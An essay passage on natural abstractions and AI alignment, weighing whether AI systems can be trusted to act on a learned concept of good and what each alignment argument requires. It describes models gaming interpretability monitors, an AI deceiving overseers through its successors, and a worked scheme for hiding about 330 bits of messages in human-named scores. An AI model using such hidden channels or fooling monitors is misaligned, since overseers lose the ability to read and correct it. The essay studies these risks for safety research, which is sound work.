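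The most demanding argument is about how much people should eventually let AI systems decide. According to *Convergent Abstraction Hypothesis*, models like Anthropic's Claude Opus 3 have led some people to think that training can find a general and possibly natural concept of good. If that is right, it would be safer to let AI systems make important decisions on their own. Keeping those decisions from them could even be risky, because developers might retrain a good AI to serve their own narrow interests.

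The post warns that the AI's concept might instead match ours in most situations but differ in a few. A capable AI that acts on its concept looks for the best available option, and this search can lead it straight to the cases where the two differ.

Suppose an AI can choose among a million plans, and its ratings match ours except that it greatly overrates ten terrible ones. If we check 1,000 plans at random, we have only about a 1% chance of seeing any of the ten. But an AI that searches all million plans for the best one will choose one of the ten every time, so its agreement with us on the other 99.999% does almost nothing to prevent a terrible choice.

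Errors don't always have such bad effects. If the AI underrated ten good plans, it would choose another good one. Avoiding plans very unlike those people had already approved, or searching less widely, would also help. But these precautions limit how freely the AI acts, and the argument was that they might be unnecessary.

Nearly all the evidence of convergence among today's models comes from ordinary pictures and text, where a few disagreements barely change the score. This evidence suits monitoring, which mostly has to work on ordinary cases. It is weak evidence of agreement under strong optimisation, since image classifiers that do well on ordinary pictures can still be fooled by small changes to them. If models agree with us because they learned from our writing, we can read them today, but we can't conclude that they would keep our concept of good as they learned more from their own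 experience.

Monitoring can run into the same problem. Dubach worries about rewarding models when their internal activity looks harmless after being translated into text. Training would then favour any activity that translates into harmless text, which might include harmful thoughts that the translation misses. The readings are most trustworthy if developers don't train against them.

Aiming an AI at a chosen concept lies between these two cases. The developers choose the target, which could be as modest as following the user's instructions, but the AI still searches for plans that score well on it. Wentworth therefore wants a target that fails gracefully when it is slightly wrong.

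The strong version of agreement matters even more if AIs design their successors. Wentworth argued in *Alignment By Default* that an AI which only tries to look as if it does what people want would design a successor that is even better at deceiving them. An AI with a basically correct model of human values wouldn't amplify errors like this, so he considered it much safer than one that is merely not disastrous at first. His argument isn't evidence that any current system has this kind of agreement.

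If convergence on "good" fails, people can still use AI systems for tasks whose results they can check. They have to keep the final say over everything else and repeat their tests whenever a system becomes more capable.

### What would change if a claim were false

Researchers would respond differently to the failure of each claim. For example, if abstractability failed for societies but held for machines and materials, they would stop looking for a general definition of values or impact. They would instead list what matters for each task, and keep AI systems away from tasks where nobody could keep that list short.

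*Natural Abstractions* suggests putting more effort into making AI systems use human concepts if machines turn out to share concepts with each other but not with people. Guide Labs, a company that develops interpretable models, reports that it has trained language models with billions of parameters that must explain their outputs in terms of factors people understand. It has also trained a protein-design model this way, which lets biochemists control individual properties of a design.

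McDougall warned that if human concepts are worse for a task, training under this approach pushes the model to score well on the understandability test while doing its real work some other way. Suppose a model must pass its reasoning through 100 scores with human names, such as "politeness". If each score can take 1,000 values, the model could use the last digit of every score to carry a hidden message of about 330 bits, and the names would still look accurate. Developers could reduce this by rounding the scores, but the model would lose some accuracy. Another response is to teach people the machines' concepts, as the chess experiment with grandmasters tried to do.

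If different kinds of learners didn't converge on similar concepts, results from one system wouldn't carry over to the next. Researchers would have to find each concept again in every new architecture and after every major round of training. They would also have a strong reason to keep using designs whose concepts they could already interpret, even if other designs performed somewhat better.

The table lists what each argument requires, using the same scale of weak, intermediate and strong versions as before.

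| Argument | Abstractability | Human-compatibility | Convergence | Other requirements |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alignment by default | Intermediate, and must include people | Must hold for values themselves | Intermediate: a broad class of predictive systems, with easy translation | Training that picks out values and not approval |
| Aiming an AI at one of its concepts | Weak | Only for the target, which could even be an unnatural concept that people and the AI share | One AI, with easy translation that survives the AI's own search | A general-purpose search and a well-chosen target |
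| Reading internal activity | Weak | Only for the concepts that people monitor | One AI, with easy translation in ordinary cases | No training that rewards fooling the reader |
| Defining "agent" and "value" | Intermediate | None for "agent", weak for "value" | None | A theory that also covers mathematical concepts |
| Learning the intended goal | Must hold for the goal, with strong discreteness | Must hold for the goal | The AI in training | No equally natural proxy, and no deception |
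| Acting on an AI's own concept of good | Must hold for "good" | Strong for "good" | Strong: agreement must survive optimisation and further learning | An AI that wants to do good |
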